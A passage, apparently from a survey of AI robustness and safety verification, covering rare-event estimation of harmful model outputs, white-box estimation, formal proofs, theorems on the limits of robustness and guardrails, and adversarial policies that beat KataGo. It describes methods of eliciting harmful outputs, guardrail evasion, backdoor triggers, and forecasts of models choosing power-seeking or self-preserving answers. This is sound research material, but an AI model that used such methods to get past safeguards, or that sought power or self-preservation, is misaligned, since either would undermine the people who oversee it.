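The constant guess stands in for plain sampling, which would nearly always return zero here. An estimate that is off by a factor of five is useful when the possible answers span a factor of 10,000. But these figures overstate how accurate the methods would be in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs using a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't know for a real rare failure.

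*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which is the worst possible answer if the failure is dangerous. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

They also tried a third approach, which splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each make up a one-in-a-billion event. Their method starts with a population of internal values and keeps those that bring the target token closest to being chosen. It then copies them, moves the copies at random, and raises the threshold for the next round. The estimate is the product of the shares kept in each round. The random moves follow a distribution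 that Parulekar and Liu fitted to the network's internal values, and some estimates were far too low because the fit was poor in the tails.

The best method depended on the penalty for each kind of error. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the splitting method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate. That tendency is reasonable for a safety test, but a method that is safe only because it happens to overestimate on eight test distributions could underestimate on another.

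All of this is very different from the failures people worry about. Wu and Hilton point out that a developer concerned about a single token could block it, and harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens or several actions. Parulekar and Liu describe 2026 work by Angell and colleagues that comes closer to measuring such failures. It fixes one prompt, pushes the model's internal values in an unsafe direction so that harmful answers become common, and reweights those answers to estimate how often the original model would give them.

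### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A model's response to a query is often random, so a query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have some chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for a few hundred queries and extrapolate to many thousands.

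Small probabilities matter because they add up. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries at one in 100,000 each, this comes to 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The forecast depends on the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which PT-LiRPA also relies on, suggests that under certain conditions −log Q(n) falls as a power of n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10^−4. Then −log Q(n) has fallen by a third, so the forecast for 10,000 queries is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and for 100,000 it is 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this power law to the ten highest probabilities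 in the test set.

They tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers calculated how likely each of four versions of Claude was to reply with one specific harmful sentence. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main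 method.

One specific sentence is a poor stand-in for harmful help in general, so in a smaller experiment Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model with one of 100,000 different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no prompt in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

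The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones. Real attackers on language models change tactics in response to refusals, but the simulated attackers didn't. The forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to much larger numbers of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude. A kind of query that appears once in a million, and is much riskier than the rest, would almost certainly not be among the top ten of a thousand.

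### Estimates from a network's weights

In later research, ARC tries to estimate failure rates by analysing the network instead of running it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this might work. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of one in 10^18. Seeing it in random tests would take about 10^18 runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million runs.

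Real networks won't divide up so neatly. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation about as long as the network, and that an algorithm given this explanation could estimate the network's average output as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The explanation could be as incomprehensible to people as the network is. If such estimates are possible, ARC plans to train models until the estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low.

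So far the method works for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. If the input to a ReLU has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ReLU's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so sampling is unnecessary. The algorithm does this kind of calculation one layer at a time, using each layer's result as the input to the next. It tracks each neuron's mean, how pairs of neurons vary together, and, if the user allows more computation, higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. In a wide random network each neuron adds up many small contributions, so those departures are small.

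If the width is n and the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks like 1/n^K. For a fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that their best version needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but most of the experiments used ReLUs. At width 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling at K = 4.

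ARC also estimated the probability that one of the network's values exceeds 3. Using as much computation as 5,695 random runs, the algorithm estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. Plain sampling with the same amount of computation does worse than guessing zero. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm was often slower than sampling because ARC hadn't optimised the code.

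ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains why this doesn't yet help with trained networks. Training can make particular high-order departures important, and the algorithm would need some kind of advice about which ones to track. Nobody has shown how to produce that advice for a large model. ARC has made the random-network problem a public contest. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the second phase, which closed in October 2026, were 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep.

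### Compact proofs of accuracy

An estimate can be wrong without anyone noticing. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers over a whole input distribution. The transformers were trained to output the largest of K numbers.

One way to prove the network's accuracy on such a small task is to run it on every possible input. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, this takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. It gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of runs by 64, so the method is infeasible for a language model.

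A shorter proof uses the way the network works. Suppose it pays most attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can then check two things separately:

1. For each pair of numbers, the network pays more attention to the larger one, by at least some measured amount.
2. For each number, copying it raises the score of the right answer by at least some measured amount.

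The first check covers 64² = 4,096 pairs and the second covers 64 numbers. The proof combines the worst case from each check to show that the network is right on most lists. If two numbers in a list are close together, the attention gap may be too small for the argument to work, and the proof then counts that list as an error even if the network gets it right. The proved accuracy is therefore lower than the true accuracy, and how much lower depends on how well the explanation matches the network.

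Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave tighter bounds. This suggests testing an explanation of how a network works by checking whether it helps to prove something about the network with little computation.

They call the main obstacle compounding structureless errors. An explanation accounts for most of what each part of a network does and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. The remainders may largely cancel in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case unless it checks them in detail, which makes the proof long again. Suppose the remainder in each part is at most 10% of the useful signal. After four parts in a row, the worst-case error is 1.1⁴ − 1, or 46% of the signal. After twenty it is 573%, and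 the bound is too loose to be useful. Interval bounds get looser with depth for a similar reason. ARC's methods avoid the problem by assuming that the unexplained remainder behaves like random noise, so they produce estimates rather than proofs.

Related work by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, proves that an explanation matches the network. They look for a circuit, which is a part of the network that does the same job as the whole when the other parts have fixed values. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, then use α,β-CROWN to prove that their scores never differ by more than a tolerance δ for any input in a region. If the circuit's top score leads by more than 2δ, the full network must give the same answer. Circuits found by sampling could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. The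 experiments used vision models that are common in verification research. The proofs cover regions around chosen inputs, so they don't bound overall accuracy.

### Guarantees for nearby distributions

A guarantee of average accuracy may no longer hold if the distribution of inputs changes. Distributionally robust optimization addresses this by training a model to have a low average loss on the worst distribution in a set around the training distribution.

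One way to define the set is by how much work it takes to turn one distribution into the other. Let c(x′, x) be the cost of moving an input from x to x′, such as the squared distance between them, and let ρ be the largest average cost that we allow. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used the following bound, which holds for every γ ≥ 0:

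worst average loss ≤ γρ + E[ max over x′ of ( L(f(x′), y) − γ c(x′, x) ) ]

The average E is over the original distribution. For any allowed way of moving the inputs, the new loss equals (L − γc) + γc. The first part is at most the maximum inside the average, and the second part averages at most γρ, so the bound holds.

Suppose the loss rises by 2 for every unit that an input moves in some direction, the cost is the squared distance, and ρ is 0.01. With γ = 10, the loss minus the penalty is greatest when an input moves by 0.1, which raises its loss by 0.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.1. Adding this net gain of 0.1 to γρ, which is also 0.1, gives a bound 0.2 above the original average loss. The bound is exact in this case, because moving every input by 0.1 uses the whole allowance ρ and raises the average loss by 0.2.

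This threat model limits the average cost over all inputs, whereas the earlier ones limit the change to each input to ε. When the cost is squared distance, an average of 0.01 lets an attacker move every input by 0.1, or move 1% of the inputs by 1 and leave the rest unchanged. A bound on the average loss also limits the error rate. If L is the cross-entropy loss, every misclassified input has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A proved average loss of 0.2 therefore means that at most 29% of inputs are misclassified, which is a fairly weak guarantee.

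Finding the maximum in the formula is as hard as finding the worst adversarial example, unless γ is large. If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the penalty outweighs the curvature of the loss, so there is only one peak and gradient ascent will find it. The result is therefore a certificate, whereas an attack might miss the worst example. But the smoothness requirement rules out ordinary ReLU networks, and a large γ makes the bound loose for all but small values of ρ. The bound also includes a term for the finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows and is larger for more complex networks.

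Another set consists of all mixtures of known groups, such as patients from different hospitals. The lowest average accuracy over these mixtures is the accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured worst-group accuracy on pictures of land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water. With ordinary training, a network averaged 97% accuracy but reached only 60% on its worst group. Training on whichever group currently had the highest loss, with strong regularization to prevent overfitting, raised worst-group accuracy to 85% and left the average at about 97%.

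Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that somebody thought to label, and rare groups need a lot of testing. If a group makes up 0.1% of inputs, a million random trials include about 1,000 from that group. Even if all million trials pass without a failure, the 3/n bound on the group's failure rate is about 0.3%, a thousand times higher than the bound for the whole population.

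## Theorems on the limits of robustness and verification

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, attacks defeat the best network on about a quarter of the test images, and the best certified accuracy is about 42%. Better methods may improve both figures, but several theorems describe settings in which no method could do much better, because of the data, the number of examples or the available computing time. It is often doubtful that real images meet the theorems' assumptions.

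### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

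Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier can't reach 99% accuracy without relying on the weak features.

An attacker who may change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of the weak features from 0.03y to −0.03y, which makes them look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The attacker can't do the same to the strong feature, because 0.06 is far too little to turn +1 into −1.

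If the strong feature is right with probability p, then any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ pδ/(1 − p)

For p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

We can check the 19% by counting. On clean data, the strong feature points to the wrong label for 5% of inputs, while the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with only 1% errors has to follow the weak features on at least four fifths of these conflicting inputs. After the attack, 95% of inputs are conflicting, but now the strong feature is the one that is right. Since these inputs look the same as the conflicting clean inputs from the other class, the classifier still follows the weak features on at least four fifths of them. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of 95%, which is 19%. (On the other 5%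 of attacked inputs, every feature points to the wrong label. A classifier that got those right would be wrong on most clean inputs.)

More data wouldn't resolve the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, because it comes from the distribution itself. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a standard linear training method reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy on this task, while training on the worst-case loss gives 95% for both.

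In experiments with linear classifiers on MNIST, the ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while the robust one didn't. Adding weaker features raised accuracy and lowered robustness. So real images contain fragile features that help accuracy. But the theorem also depends on the assumption that robust features sometimes indicate the wrong label, and the MNIST experiment can't show that this holds for photographs.

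### Are image classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the conflict between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent in real images. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, after excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images from ImageNet and SVHN.

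| Dataset | Between training images | From test to training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, some classes | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

They then proved that if all possible images of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy under every change smaller than r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest possible image. After a change smaller than r, an image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. If the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.212 held for all possible images, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255.

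The theorem requires a gap between all possible images from different classes, but the measurements cover only a sample. This matters a lot in high dimensions, as the task of Tsipras and colleagues with 10,000 weak features shows. Two random inputs from opposite classes almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 50 times what the attacker may change. A sample from this task would easily pass the distance test, even though no classifier for it is both very accurate and robust. Large distances between sampled images are therefore weak evidence that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution.

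There is better evidence that current training methods cause part of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Robust networks did much worse on test images than on training images, and dropout narrowed the gap. Both accuracies have also risen together on CIFAR-10 since 2017, which would be surprising if networks were already close to an unavoidable trade-off.

### Learning a robust classifier

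Even if a robust classifier exists, training may not find it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In their task, the two classes have normal distributions with means θ and −θ, where the entries of θ have magnitude about 1. The noise in each entry has a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4), where d is the input dimension. A single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. But any algorithm needs at least about ε²√d examples to learn a classifier that is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size ε, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

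The reason is similar to why random noise is much less harmful than an attack. A learner can estimate θ by multiplying each example by its label and averaging the results. With n examples, each entry of the estimate is off by about σ/√n. These errors mostly cancel on a clean input, but an attacker can make them add up to a misclassification unless ε × σ/√n is below about 1. So n must exceed about ε²σ², which grows as ε²√d. For a fixed ε, the extra data needed grows as √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. Image classes aren't two round clouds of points, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how the requirement might scale.

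*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a harsher limit. For any dataset size, there is a family of tasks for which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%. For example, suppose each input has 40 robust features that are each +1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of their pattern. There are about a trillion patterns, so a million examples cover almost none of them. If each input also has one tiny feature that gives away the label, a learner can get perfect clean accuracy from it, but an attacker can erase that feature, and then the learner has to guess.

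Image labels aren't arbitrary, since a slightly different image of a dog is still an image of a dog, so a learner with suitable built-in assumptions could do much better on images than the average over this family. The theorem does show that even if a robust classifier exists, there is no guarantee that anyone can learn it from the available data.

Computing time can also be the obstacle. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn proved in 2018 that if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can often find one from relatively few examples. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible tasks. In the 40-feature example that logarithm is about a trillion, so the two results are consistent. They also constructed a task that has a robust classifier which a few examples are enough to identify. Any algorithm that uses the data only through averages needs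 exponentially many steps to find it, and most practical training methods work roughly this way.

The construction hides the robust information along one secret direction. Anyone who knows the direction can read off the label reliably, but the data look like ordinary random noise to an algorithm that only computes averages. As before, an easy but fragile feature also reveals the label. The distribution is hard by design, and nobody has shown that photographs hide their robust features this way.

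### How many weights smoothness needs

Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness* (2021) concerns the size of the network. Suppose a network with p weights fits n training examples with d inputs each, including some of the random noise in their labels. Under the theorem's assumptions, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(nd/p)

About n weights are enough to fit the data, but then L is at least about √d. Keeping L near 1 takes about n × d weights.

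The argument starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before looking at the labels. The theorem assumes that the inputs are so spread out that such a function is nearly constant on most of them, varying by only about L/√d. It is therefore unlikely to match random noise, and the chance that it does so on n examples is about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights of limited size can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p has to be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

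CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 154 million. For ImageNet it is about 193 billion, nearly 100 times the size of the largest LipNeXt network. These figures probably overestimate the number of weights needed, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related and images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. The bound also doesn't apply to a network that ignores the label noise instead of fitting it. Having enough weights isn't sufficient either, because an enormous network trained in the ordinary way can still have a huge Lipschitz constant.

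### Why small error sets can be close to everything

In 2018, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues studied a task where one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A classifier can separate the classes perfectly by measuring the length of the input. But if a trained network misclassifies 0.1% of the inner sphere, a typical point on that sphere is within about 0.14 of a misclassified one, even though the other class is 0.3 away.

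The proof uses the fact that, among error sets of a given size, the one furthest from typical points is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. In d dimensions, the position of a random point along any one direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.045 for d = 500. A cap containing 0.1% of the sphere starts 3.09 standard deviations from the centre, or 0.14. Half of all points are within about 0.14 of the cap, and any other error set of the same size is at least as close to typical points.

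A typical distance of 0.3 would require an error rate of about one in 100 billion. On this task, a model must therefore become more accurate to become more robust, whereas on the task of Tsipras and colleagues, gaining the last few points of accuracy eliminates robustness. Neither relationship holds for data in general.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved a related result that doesn't depend on an error rate. Their inputs are images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which together form a cube. Let U be the highest density that a class's images reach anywhere in the cube, relative to a uniform distribution. If a classifier gives the class's label to less than half of the cube, then all of the class's images are either misclassified or within ℓ2 distance ε of an image that gets another label, except for a share of at most about U × exp(−πε²).

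For U = 1 and ε = 2, the exceptions are a few in a million. But if a class confines each of 3,072 pixel values to half its range, U is 2^3,072. The theorem is still correct for such a class, but the bound is useless until ε reaches about 26, which is almost half the cube's corner-to-corner distance of 55.

### What human vision suggests

People can still recognise photographs after changes that make neural networks misclassify them. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* treats this as proof that accurate and robust classifiers exist for many visual tasks. Human vision on photographs probably doesn't meet the assumptions of the geometric theorems, in which case it doesn't contradict them.

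Gilmer and colleagues' result assumes a nonzero error rate. People supply the labels for image datasets, so by that standard human vision has no errors and the result doesn't apply to it. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers any classifier, including a person. If people are robust on photographs, photographs must be so concentrated in a small part of the cube of possible pixel values that the theorem's bound is useless. This is plausible, because almost every random combination of pixel values looks like static.

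The typical distance to an error also depends on how many directions images vary in. With 0.1% errors, the cap calculation gives a distance of 0.8% of the input's length in 150,528 dimensions. If photographs behaved like points on a sphere with only 50 dimensions, the distance would be 44%. Human vision therefore suggests that the assumption of spread-out data is wrong for photographs and that much more robust networks are possible, but it doesn't show how to train them.

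Nobody knows how robust people are in the worst case. Researchers can't calculate gradients through a person's brain, so they mostly test people on images made to fool networks. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes whether vulnerable inputs exist near the data from whether a particular attack can reach them. Human vision might have many vulnerable inputs that nobody can find. Tsipras and colleagues note that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, people may have given up a little accuracy for robustness.

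### Why exact verification is hard

Verification is hard regardless of the data. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in their 2017 Reluplex paper that deciding whether any input violates a given property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

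The usual starting point is 3-SAT. Given a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", the task is to find true or false values for the variables that satisfy every clause. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, turns such a list into a network that counts satisfied clauses:

1. Each variable gets one input z, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The formula 2ReLU(z − ½) − 2ReLU(z − 1) is 1 if the variable is true and 0 if it is false. Two more ReLUs do the same for "not a".
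2. For each clause, add up the values of its three parts to get s. Then ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) is 1 if at least one part is true, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up the results for all clauses.

If the formula has m clauses, the network's output can reach m only if some assignment satisfies all of them. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't change this, because rounding them to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. A verifier that could always decide whether the output stays below m would therefore solve 3-SAT. The network is also small, with 1,201 nodes for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses.

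Deciding whether a violation exists is in NP because a counterexample can be checked in polynomial time. The complementary problem, deciding whether there are no violations, is co-NP-complete.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is co-NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, on any input region that contains a ball, however small. According to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), a sound and complete verifier can't be fast on average after random noise is added to the weights of an arbitrary network, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly.

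A backdoor trigger is a pattern that makes a network misbehave whatever the rest of the input is. To find one, a verifier has to search over patterns and check each one against every input. Wurm proved that if each part of the trigger comes from a fixed list of values, this problem is one level above robustness verification in a standard ranking of problem difficulty.

These are all worst-case results. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple algorithm that lists every region of input space on which the network is linear. With n ReLUs per layer, h hidden layers and d inputs, there can be about n^(hd) regions. An ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 ReLUs and five inputs, so the formula gives about 10^51 regions. Yet the best verifier usually takes less than three seconds to check a property of such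 a network, because it can rule out most of the regions without listing them.

NP-hardness means that, unless P = NP, no sound and complete verifier is fast on every ReLU network. A verifier can still be fast if it may answer "unknown", and special network designs can make exact answers easy to compute. For example, Froese and colleagues show that computing the Lipschitz constant for ℓ1 distance takes polynomial time when all weights after the first layer are non-negative.

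### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

NP-hardness doesn't give a specific running time. To get one, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes it. According to Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity, the running time is a polynomial factor times

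2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which ETH had ruled out.

Several bounds on verification had assumed ETH. In a version of their paper dated seven weeks before ETH was refuted, Froese and colleagues used it to argue that their listing algorithm was essentially optimal. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) used it to argue that no fast algorithm can even approximate that constant well. In the table, N is the length of the problem's description, and "slower than d" describes how the exponent of N grows.

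| Result for ReLU networks | Assumed ETH? | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a violation is NP-complete | no | stands |
| Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any constant factor is NP-hard, with at least two hidden layers | no | stands |
| Verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d | no | stands |
| For a fixed depth, no algorithm has an exponent that grows slower than d | yes | unsupported |
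| With one input, no algorithm has an exponent that grows slower than the number of layers | yes | unsupported |
| No polynomial-time algorithm approximates the local Lipschitz constant within a factor close to the network's size | yes | unsupported as stated |

The unsupported results may still be true. Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH may hold for other reasons. The last result in the table probably holds if P ≠ NP, because it relies on a graph problem being hard to approximate, and David Zuckerman proved in 2007 that approximating it is NP-hard.

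W[1]-hardness is evidence that the exponent of N must grow with d at all. The hardness proof doesn't assume ETH, but the result is evidence only if we believe that W[1]-hard problems have no algorithm with a fixed exponent. ETH implied this, so there is now one less reason to believe it.

The new algorithm doesn't give us a faster verifier. Fortnow notes that it yields no improvement for Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Verification seems to have the same problem, since describing weights and real-valued inputs with true-or-false variables takes many variables for each ReLU. The improvement is also tiny at realistic sizes. For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.97 with base-2 logarithms, before counting the hidden constant. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of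 the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers use.

The same post lists P versus NP among the problems that AI hasn't solved. If P = NP, the NP-hardness theorems would still be true, but a polynomial-time verifier would exist.

### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Some recent theorems use logic to claim much broader limits. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. The paper applies this to guardrails, the filters and rules that stop an AI system from responding to unacceptable prompts, and concludes that whatever guardrails a system has, some adversarial prompts will evade them.

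The proof uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks. This statement is true for some x, because there are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of up to n bits. A program can search through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until a checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then output that x.

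Suppose n is a million. Writing down that number takes 20 bits, and the rest of the search program might take 10,000. If the checker accepted a proof, this program of about 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly requires a program of more than a million bits. A correct checker therefore can't accept a proof of the statement for any x, although the statement is true for infinitely many x.

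This is a valid argument about what a checker can prove, but it doesn't show that a harmful prompt gets through. A filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and every x in the proof is by definition a prompt that the policy blocks. A filter that rejects everything is useless but lets no harmful prompt through, and the theorem applies to its checker too. The paper's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap. It even counts the statement being false as a success for the theorem, because a correct checker won't verify a false statement.

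NIST (2026), the US standards institute where Vassilev works, announced the result as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. That advice is sensible because attackers keep finding new prompts that work, but the proof doesn't strengthen that evidence. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof doesn't show attackers how to construct such a prompt.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves a more carefully limited result. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones, and every decision needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem shows that the two rulebooks can't both be complete for any of three requirements:

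- The program never performs a forbidden operation. Running the program will eventually expose any violation, but no rulebook can certify every safe program.
- The program's published output doesn't depend on a secret. No rulebook can confirm every violation or every compliant program.
- The program eventually answers every request. Again, no rulebook can do either.

The proof uses the halting problem. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and then performs the forbidden operation. The program is safe only if the computation never ends, and Turing proved that no procedure can recognise every computation that never ends. For example, a program could search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden operation if it finds one. Certifying that this program is safe would prove Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742.

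Neural networks that classify images always finish after a fixed number of steps, so this theorem doesn't limit their verifiers. The theorem does matter for AI agents that write and run programs of unlimited length. If programs are limited to T steps, every requirement becomes decidable, but a checker that is always right must run for about T steps on some programs.

Neither logical theorem measures how often a safeguard fails or how much work an attacker needs to make it fail. A gatekeeper is incomplete whether it wrongly rejects one safe program in 10^30 or half of them. Pérez-Acle explicitly gives no probability of harm, and reports from simulations with 2.2 million random programs that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs and isn't typical. The gatekeeper can also avoid running any unsafe program by refusing everything it can't certify. A simple version would admit only programs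 that don't contain the forbidden operation and can't create it while running. This would reject some safe programs, because a program can contain the operation but never execute it.

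## Go programs and language models under attack

Image classifiers make many ordinary mistakes, so their fragility could come from limited ability and disappear as AI systems improve. The board game Go is a good test of this idea because Go programs play far better than most people ever could. Go also restricts an attacker to legal moves, and playing well doesn't conflict with being hard to beat.

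In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits per move, and more visits make KataGo stronger.

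### An adversary that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and KataGo didn't learn during the attack. The training worked as follows:

1. Start the adversary with random weights, which encourages it to look for weaknesses instead of copying KataGo's style.
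2. Play games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and train only on the adversary's own moves.
3. Search ahead before each move, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. When the adversary wins often enough, switch to a later version of KataGo or give KataGo more search.

Training the first adversary took only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games that followed.

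They repeated the attack with the rule in place. The new adversary was trained with about 14% as much computation as KataGo and found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

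| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
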